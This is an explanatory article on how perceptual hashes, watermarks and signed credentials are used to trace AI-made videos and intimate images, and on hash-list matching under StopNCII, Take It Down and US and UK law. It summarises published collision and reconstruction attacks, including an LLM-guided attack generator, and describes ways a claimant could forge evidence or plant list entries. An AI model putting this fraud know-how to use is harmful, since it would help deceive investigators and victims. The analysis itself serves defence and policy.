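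Apple chose the threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. It assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million, although it had measured only 3 in 100 million. These odds apply only to accidental matches. Anyone who can make one matching picture can make 30 and send them all to the same person, so protection against a deliberate attack had to come from the second hash and the reviewers.

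Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Vice that false matches could only annoy Apple's reviewers until the company filtered them out. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final system to have collisions too. Educated Guesswork also said that the collision changed little, but noted that human review works badly when there is a huge amount to review. Apple later withdrew the plan, so the second hash never faced a real attack.

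### What collision attacks have achieved

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) had demonstrated the problem at Facebook a year earlier, in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*. They took pairs of photos and altered one until its hash was identical to the other's. With full knowledge of the algorithm, they succeeded for 94.1% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the hash. Simple hashes such as pHash, which contain no neural network, were about as vulnerable as the others.

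They also found that an attacker doesn't need to know the whole algorithm. If two pictures become identical at any intermediate step, such as after the software shrinks them, every later step gives the same result for both. Some of their collisions therefore carried over to hashes of a different length or to a different network.

Struppek and colleagues forced a NeuralHash collision for 90.81% of 10,000 photos. The altered photos had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, though some showed conspicuous patches of colour. For each photo, the researchers chose the closest target from the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures. If NeuralHash's bits behaved like coin tosses, that target would be about 29 bits away, compared with 48 for one picked at random. The test fairly represents an attacker who wants to match any entry on a long list, but a claimant who has to match one video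 would have a harder task.

For years, PhotoDNA's secrecy kept researchers from studying its internal steps. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA. The hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so two pictures with different colours but the same sum at every pixel get the same hash. The paper's attacks take seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use.

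The table compares these results with an earlier attack by Prokos and colleagues on PDQ and PhotoDNA. That attack took three to four hours per run.

| Study | Hash | What the attacker had | What counted as a match | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | Three simple hashes, 256 bits | The full algorithm | Identical hash | 97% to 100% |
| Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | Six neural-network hashes, 256 bits | The full algorithm | Identical hash | 94% to 100% |
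| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | The full algorithm | Identical to the closest of 20,580 hashes | 91% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Only the output hashes | Within 90 of 256 bits | 30 of 30 pairs |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Only the output hashes | Total difference below 1,800 | 17 of 30 pairs |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | The full algorithm | Identical hash | Close to or at 100% |

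The perfect score on PDQ makes the attack look more effective than it is, because it was measured at a distance of 90 bits, almost three times Meta's recommended threshold. In one of the examples shown, the two pictures started only 112 bits apart. With enough time, Prokos and colleagues reached an exact match for every pair, but the pictures became very noisy. In the example they show, the damage was already obvious at 38 bits. A claimant who has to get within 31 bits of a video frame would therefore probably need to present a visibly damaged photo. The looser threshold of 50 bits that helps the woman find a true match would also make his task easier.

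*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite attack programs repeatedly, keeping the best versions. On 30 pairs of pictures, these programs reached the target hash at least as often as earlier black-box attacks, with far fewer queries and less visible change. They worked against pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. A score combining success, queries and distortion improved by 38.3% for PDQ and 8.1% for PhotoDNA over the best starting program. Limiting queries, one of the better defences against evasion, may therefore protect less against false matches than the older attacks suggested.

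### Checking with a second method and a person

If a claimant alters an unrelated photo to match under PDQ, a second method that works quite differently will be no more likely to match it than any other unrelated photo. If the second method has a false-match rate of one in a million and the claimant doesn't know about it, his chance of passing both is about one in a million, even if he can always pass PDQ.

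Roboflow, a computer-vision company, used CLIP to compare the two pictures from the 2021 NeuralHash collision. CLIP distinguished them easily, linking the real one to words about dogs and the constructed one to words such as "generated". Roboflow argues that making one picture that fools both networks would be substantially harder than fooling NeuralHash alone. It would still be possible, since an attacker who knows both networks can target both.

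The two methods have to be independent, meaning that pictures that collide under one are no more likely than others to collide under the second. Educated Guesswork gives the extreme case of a second hash computed from the first, which would look completely different but still have every collision the first one has. PDQ and pHash are a less obvious example of dependence, because two pictures with the same small brightness grid could match under both. Combining a hash with a patch-by-patch comparison would be a better choice.

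Requiring both methods to match also loses some true matches. If the hash finds 60 of 100 true sources and the second method confirms 90% of those, the two together find 54.

Having a person compare the pictures is a strong check because the attacks change a picture's hash without changing what it shows. If the claimant's photo shows a beach and the clip shows a woman in a café, anyone who looks at both will see that the match is false, whatever the similarity score. Prokos and colleagues note that human verification makes such attacks less effective against scanning systems that run on a company's servers.

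A claimant with a real photo of the same café is harder to catch. His picture may already be close to the clip's opening frame, so a slight alteration could bring it within the threshold. It would also score high on embedding similarity because the resemblance is real. The reviewer would have to compare small details, such as the passer-by in the window, and inspect the photo's original file for signs of editing.

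### Copied watermarks

A random 100-bit message hardly ever matches by accident, but anyone with the marking software can write a message into any picture. A claimant could register a photo, download someone else's video, add the photo's message to every frame and post the result as evidence. Someone without the software might estimate the faint pattern in a marked photo and add it to another picture. This is probably easier if every photo carries the same pattern, as in Flow of Truth.

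A watermark added to the video afterwards may be too clean. Even WaTeRFlow lost about 15% of its bits, on average, between the photo and the video, so a message that can be read almost perfectly in the last frame of a lively clip is suspicious. A mark that came from the photo should also move with the woman's head and be missing from the side of her face that the model made up. But a careful forger could weaken the mark on purpose, so a worn mark doesn't prove that the claim is true.

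It is safer to read the mark from a copy of the video that the claimant has never handled, preferably the first upload. If only the claimant's copy contains the mark, someone probably added it later.

### Credentials signed for false content

A signed record can also be false even when its signature is valid. In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures to the C2PA standard. A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon discovered that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode allowed the camera to sign pictures it had not taken. He did not have to break the encryption, as heise online reported in *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

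The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's service. Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon later revoked the certificates it had issued. Nikon told users by email that the affected credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

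Even after that, the usual validation tools accepted the pug picture, because by default they did not check whether the signer's certificate had been revoked. When Horshack switched that check on, the picture failed validation. An investigator should therefore confirm that the validator checks for revocation, and not rely on a green tick on a website. The revocation also left honest photographers without their proof, since it covered every certificate issued between the service's launch and its suspension.

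Even a flawless camera can sign a misleading photo. If a claimant displays a frame of the café clip on a good screen and photographs it, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photo it took. The date can expose this, because a signature from March can't show that the picture existed before a video posted in February. The camera's owner can set its clock, so the investigator should use a time-stamp from an outside authority if there is one.

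### A still passed off as the original

In the simplest fraud, which requires no attack on any algorithm, the claimant pauses the video, saves a frame and says it is the photo somebody animated. The frame will pass hash comparison, embedding comparison and human review because it comes from the video. Control photographs won't expose the fraud either, because the saved frame will score higher than all of them.

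A frame saved from the video may match it too closely to be the source photo. The generator changes the fine detail of a real source photo, but a saved frame already has the generator's version, including any wrong letters on the café sign. The saved frame may also match best in the middle of the clip, after the woman has turned her head.

The investigator should ask for the original file. A 12-megapixel phone photo has about 30 times as many pixels as a 768 by 512 frame, so it should show details that appear in no frame of the video. If the generator cropped a 4:3 photo to 3:2, the original also has strips along the top or bottom that the video never shows unless the camera moves there. A claimant can use AI software to enlarge a still from the video and invent the missing strips, but can't be sure they will match the real place. The investigator can go there and check, for example by reading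 the part of a sign that the video cuts off.

Other shots from the same session are harder to fake. A claimant who has only the video can present more of its frames as photographs, but these will show nothing that isn't in the video. He could generate new pictures, but he would have to keep the folds, shadows and background consistent across all of them.

Camera metadata, such as the phone model, time and place, is easy to edit, so it is weak support for a claim. It is more useful when it contradicts the claim, for example by giving a time when the café was closed. The investigator can also check the alleged photo for AI generators' watermarks. A watermark such as SynthID could mean that the alleged photo is a frame of the generated clip, but it could also come from touching up a real photo with an AI tool.

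An earlier dated copy is usually the best evidence, as long as someone other than the claimant keeps the record of its date. The platform's record that the woman posted her café photo two summers ago would be enough, and an email to a friend or a backup on another company's server might be too. A date on a file in her own folder would not be enough, because she could have changed it.

Even a reliable date shows only that the photo came before the video's publication. A claimant who generated the video himself could post a still from it, wait a month, and then release the video from an anonymous account. The generator company's logs could expose this by showing that the video came from a text prompt or that the request came from his account.

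An honest owner can also fail some of these checks. If the woman has changed phones since then and kept only the small copy from Instagram, she has no original file, no metadata and perhaps no neighbouring shots. But the post would still have its date, and her friend may still have the four pictures.

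## Checking every upload on a platform

An investigator can spend an afternoon on the café clip, but a platform that receives millions of files a day must compare each one with a *hash list*, a shared database of hashes of reported images and videos, usually within seconds. At that volume, errors too rare to matter in the woman's one-to-one check happen every day.

### Why a tiny error rate still produces false alarms

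Suppose, with invented figures, that users upload 10 million videos a day, that the platform checks 8 frames from each, and that the list holds 5 million hashes. The number of comparisons is

10,000,000 × 8 × 5,000,000 = 4 × 10^14 a day.

Each harmless video goes through 40 million comparisons, so at a false-match rate of one in a trillion (10^−12), about one in 25,000 triggers a false alarm. With 10 million harmless videos a day, that produces 400 false alarms.

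The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how much listed material people upload. If 500 of the day's videos contain listed material and the system catches 300 of them, 43% of the 700 alarms are real. If only 50 videos contain it and the system catches 30, the share falls to 7%, even though the software is just as accurate.

A false-match rate of one in a trillion is also hard to confirm. By the 3/n rule from the section on perceptual hashes, confirming it takes about three trillion independent comparisons without a false match. About 2.5 million photos form that many pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they share photos.

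False matches also cluster on particular list entries. If one listed portrait, taken against a plain wall, matched one frame in 100,000, it would cause 800 alarms a day, twice the calculated total. The platform should count alarms for each entry and apply a stricter threshold to entries that match too often.

At two minutes per alarm, 400 alarms take about 13 hours of review. If the platform loosened the threshold to catch more altered copies and the false-match rate rose a hundredfold, the 40,000 false alarms would take about 170 people a full day to review.

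Computing time is less of a problem, because the software can skip most comparisons. It can cut each 256-bit PDQ hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one pair of corresponding pieces differs in at most one bit, because two or more differences in every pair would total at least 32. The software fully compares only the list entries that have such a piece, which would be about 21,000 of the 5 million if the hashes were random. This doesn't change the number of false alarms, because the skipped entries could not have matched.

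### What the hash-sharing programmes accept

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults add hashes of their own intimate images to a list. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), does the same for people pictured before they turned 18. Both services compute the hash on the person's own device and send only the hash (SWGfL and NCMEC, 2026).

StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photos and MD5 for videos. Take It Down uses PDQ. In 2023, it received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes, according to Hawkes and colleagues.

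Neither organisation sees the pictures or searches for them. Participating platforms compare the hashes with what users upload. Under StopNCII, a match goes to the platform's moderators, who apply the platform's own rules. NCMEC says Take It Down's partners "may scan" their public or unencrypted services, so adding an image's hash to the list doesn't guarantee that a platform will check for it. Take It Down is anonymous, so it can't tell people about matches. StopNCII gives each person a case number and a PIN for following the case or withdrawing the hashes.

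Neither StopNCII nor Take It Down accepts the ordinary café photo or the clip of the woman putting down her cup. StopNCII requires nude or sexual content, including images of people in underwear, and Take It Down requires nude, partially nude or sexually explicit content.

If the man had made a sexual video from the photo, she could list the video with StopNCII, which accepts deepfakes if the person shown has access to the file. StopNCII advises people to hash a few screenshots along with a video, because its video hashes and image hashes have different formats. The screenshots are important because recompressing a video changes its MD5 hash.

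A teenager in the same position may have trouble using Take It Down. The service covers explicit images whether they are real or AI-made, according to NCMEC, but it instructs users to submit from the device that took the image and not to download anything in order to submit it. If a classmate generated the video, the original is on the classmate's device, and NCMEC directs the victim to its CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation.

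If a programme did accept the clothed photo, the platform would have to compare its hash with frames from videos as well as with other photos. As in the woman's one-to-one check, PDQ would do best on a clip that opens with the whole photo and would probably miss one made with reference conditioning. It may or may not catch the video if the man removed her clothes with an image editor before animating the picture. The background would still match, but the more of the frame her body fills, the more of the hash would change.

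If a platform listed ordinary photos, it would also flag every harmless copy, including her own post from two summers ago. A list of source photos would need a different rule that sends a match to review only if the upload is a sexual video.

### What the law requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. The platform must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual.

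The duty, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, has applied since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Violations can cost $53,088 each. The FTC's guidance covers AI-made images and states that people don't have to report every duplicate. It only suggests hashing and sharing the hashes with StopNCII and NCMEC.

The Act doesn't define "identical". On a strict reading, a file with one changed bit is not an identical copy, so a repost that the platform has recompressed wouldn't count. A broader reading would include any file that shows the same video. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the duty to find copies among the Act's uncertain points.

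Neither reading covers a second video made from the same photo, because its frames would be different. The woman would have to find it and send another request. The Act touches on derivation, since its definition of a "digital forgery" includes images made by altering an authentic one, but she doesn't need to prove which photo the man used. The video must be intimate, identify her and, under the definition, look authentic to a reasonable person.

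The UK has gone further on copies. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also requires platforms to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The wording before the House of Lords in April extended the duty to content that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). That should cover a cropped or recompressed copy, but it would be difficult to apply to a new video with different movements, and harder still to apply to the clothed photo. A provider need not act if it considers that the content isn't intimate or that the report didn't come from the person shown or somebody acting for them (UK government, *Delegated powers memorandum*, 2026).

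Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has also recommended that platforms look for listed images without waiting for a report. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) apply this measure to large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. They also apply it to three kinds of high-risk service: pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users. The check covers publicly shared content, including content already on the service.

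Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non-consensual intimate images* reports that Ofcom has formally issued the amended codes, effective from 30 September. According to Ofcom (2026), platforms had to have hash matching in place by that date or show that something else works equally well. Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue, and it plans to consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour duty to its codes.

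The measure calls for perceptual hashing but allows exact hashing for video if the platform's list doesn't support anything better. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) sets StopNCII as the minimum standard for other lists, and StopNCII uses MD5, an exact hash, for video. A platform could therefore follow the measure and still miss any recompressed copy of a listed video, unless it also compares frames with hashes of screenshots.

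None of these rules requires a platform to search for videos derived from an ordinary photo. They cover a derived video only if the video itself is intimate and someone has already reported or listed it or a copy of it.

### An order of checks that a platform could run

A platform that still wanted to look for derived videos could combine the methods, starting with those that need little computation and using the more demanding ones only on the remaining videos.

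An exact hash check computes one hash per file and looks it up without comparing it with every entry. This catches unaltered reposts with almost no computation, and accidental false matches practically never happen. SHA-256 is safer than MD5 because an attacker can make two files with the same MD5 hash.

Perceptual hashing catches compressed and resized copies of listed images, and videos that open with a listed photo. In the Australian police test, hashing took 0.08 seconds per image on a laptop. At that speed, hashing 80 million frames a day would take about 74 such laptops running around the clock. The 5 million PDQ hashes take up 160 megabytes.

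*Embedding search* can find clips whose frames no longer closely match the photo. It requires a neural network to process every frame, and an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes up 64 times as much space as a PDQ hash. The bigger obstacle is that StopNCII and Take It Down supply neither embeddings nor pictures, so the platform can search only for images that it has removed itself or that a complainant has chosen to hand over.

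Software then compares the local detail of each remaining pair of pictures, patch by patch. This is too slow for the full search and requires the original photo, but it rejects pictures that merely share a layout and most pictures that somebody altered so that their hashes would match.

A human reviewer decides after looking at the upload, its neighbouring frames and, if the complainant supplied it, the photo. This is the most expensive check, and it exposes someone's intimate images to one more person. But a reviewer can notice that a flagged video is a news report about deepfakes.

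Suppose complainants have given the platform 10,000 photos, and a classifier finds that 1% of the 10 million uploads are sexual. With 8 frames each, those 100,000 videos require

100,000 × 8 × 10,000 = 8 × 10^9 comparisons.

If the embedding search has a false-match rate of one in a million, it produces 8,000 false candidates a day. If the detailed comparison wrongly keeps 1% of those, reviewers get 80 false alarms a day. Without the classifier, they would get 8,000 false alarms a day. The classifier will miss some sexual videos, but the platform can still remove them when somebody reports them.

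The number of matches a person should review depends on how reliable the earlier checks have been. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more review when the platform uses a loose threshold or unverified hashes, and less when matches are dependable and review would delay a removal. It also recommends that platforms consider how a mistake could harm the uploader, such as through a lost account or lost advertising income, and how quickly they could reverse it. Reviewers should examine some unflagged content too, to find what the system missed.

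### Planted list entries and appeals

Because the picture never leaves the person's device, nobody can check it before its hash goes on the list. Someone could submit a politician's campaign photo, or a video that an adult performer sells legally, and its hash would be indistinguishable from the others.

Ofcom deals with this by separating *verified hashes*, which someone confirmed to be of abusive content when adding them, from unverified ones. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should have the upload reviewed. A reviewer would see that the campaign photo isn't abusive. The performer's video is harder to judge, because it is sexual and the reviewer can't tell from it whether she consented to its publication.

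An appeal lets the uploader provide evidence the reviewer didn't have, such as a contract or a statement from the person shown. A different reviewer should decide it. If the appeal succeeds, the platform has to restore the video and remove the hash, or the next upload will fail in the same way. The workload can be modest. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the 400 daily false alarms, four people a day would have grounds to appeal.

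Ofcom's measure relies on the appeal and complaint procedures elsewhere in its codes. The American Act gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal, and it protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if it was lawful. A platform under a 48-hour deadline therefore has little legal reason to keep a doubtful video online.

Attackers could exploit the process for removing wrong entries. Under Ofcom's measure, a platform that finds a harmless upload behind a perceptual match should conclude that the listed hash is wrong only if the two hashes are exactly equal. This is sensible for accidental matches, since a near match could be a false one. But an attacker who wanted a victim's genuine entry deleted could upload a harmless picture engineered to match it exactly. Before deleting an entry, a platform should therefore check whether the upload also matches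 under a different hash, or ask the list's operator to contact the person who submitted the entry, if possible.

### What a hash gives away about the picture

People who use these services trust that a hash doesn't reveal their picture. NCMEC tells them that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues dispute this because their network reconstructed faces from hashes of celebrity portraits. Training the network took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015.

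Each result's score is the share of bits that match between the hashes of the reconstruction and the original. The table gives the average scores under three hashes, including aHash, a simple one that records which parts of a small version of the picture are brighter than average.

| Hash that the network reversed | Score under aHash | Score under PDQ | Score under NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
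| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

Unrelated photos already agree on about half of their PDQ bits, so Hawkes and colleagues are mistaken in interpreting a score of 50% as recovering half of the picture's features. The scores in the PDQ column are only slightly above chance. Portraits with the same framing will agree more often than random photos, which probably explains part of the other scores too. The strongest evidence is the example pictures, which even show some of the background. PhotoDNA, which has the longest hash, gave the best results.

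Madden and colleagues got more reassuring results when they tested handwritten digits, celebrity faces and varied photos of animals and vehicles. Reconstruction failed on the varied photos. It partly worked on digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes. They explain that digits have similar layouts, as do portraits, so a network can produce something plausible by learning the typical layout. Flipping 10% of the hash bits, their proposed defence against evasion, also changed the reconstructions considerably.

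Both studies found that PhotoDNA reveals the most. Their results for PDQ differ, partly because they trained different networks and partly because Hawkes and colleagues count a correct hair colour as a leak, while Madden and colleagues ask whether anyone could recognise the person. Neither study used intimate pictures, which often repeat poses and so might be closer to portraits than to varied photos.

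Even if nobody can reverse the hashes, anyone who has both the list and a copy of the picture can compute its hash and find out whether the person reported it. An abusive former partner who works at a participating platform might be able to do this.

Hawkes and colleagues propose *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that would show a platform only the reported hashes that also occur among its own files. They acknowledge that no existing protocol fits a system with a small list of reports, billions of platform files and an independent operator between them. A plain intersection would also find only identical hashes and miss the near matches that make a perceptual hash useful.

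They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and received no reply. Until such a system exists, they advise people to submit a hash only if the picture is already online or they have serious reason to expect it will be soon. When a blackmailer is threatening someone with an intimate picture, the chance to block it will often outweigh the risk that an attacker might make a blurred reconstruction from the hash. That risk is harder to justify for a picture that nobody else has.

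### Sites that don't take part

All of these checks depend on the platform's cooperation, and people who run a site to publish AI-made sexual imagery have no reason to check uploads against a list of it. In September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites that hosted such imagery, mostly of celebrities and public figures. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the sites' operators and users had turned photos of about 1,200 people into sexual images and videos. In June, federal authorities had seized two other domains with thousands of forged images and videos.

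The American removal duty covers such sites, because the Act includes services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. In a template letter, the FTC warns "nudify" sites, which generate nude pictures of real people, that it regards them as covered. An operator using a foreign host may ignore the warning. Seizing the domain then stops people from reaching the site, but copies that visitors have downloaded remain in circulation.

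Hash matching also fails in encrypted messaging services, where the platform can't see the files. On participating services, it misses pictures that don't show nudity. Cole describes altered images on X that show women in more revealing clothes than they wore in the original photos. Neither StopNCII nor Take It Down would accept many of these images or the woman's café clip.

If the authorities seize a site and obtain its files, they can run a search that the operator would never have run. People who come forward can supply their own photos, and investigators can compare these with every video on the seized servers. Comparing 1,000 photos with 120 frames from each of 10,000 videos takes 1.2 billion comparisons. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, the search would produce about one false match.
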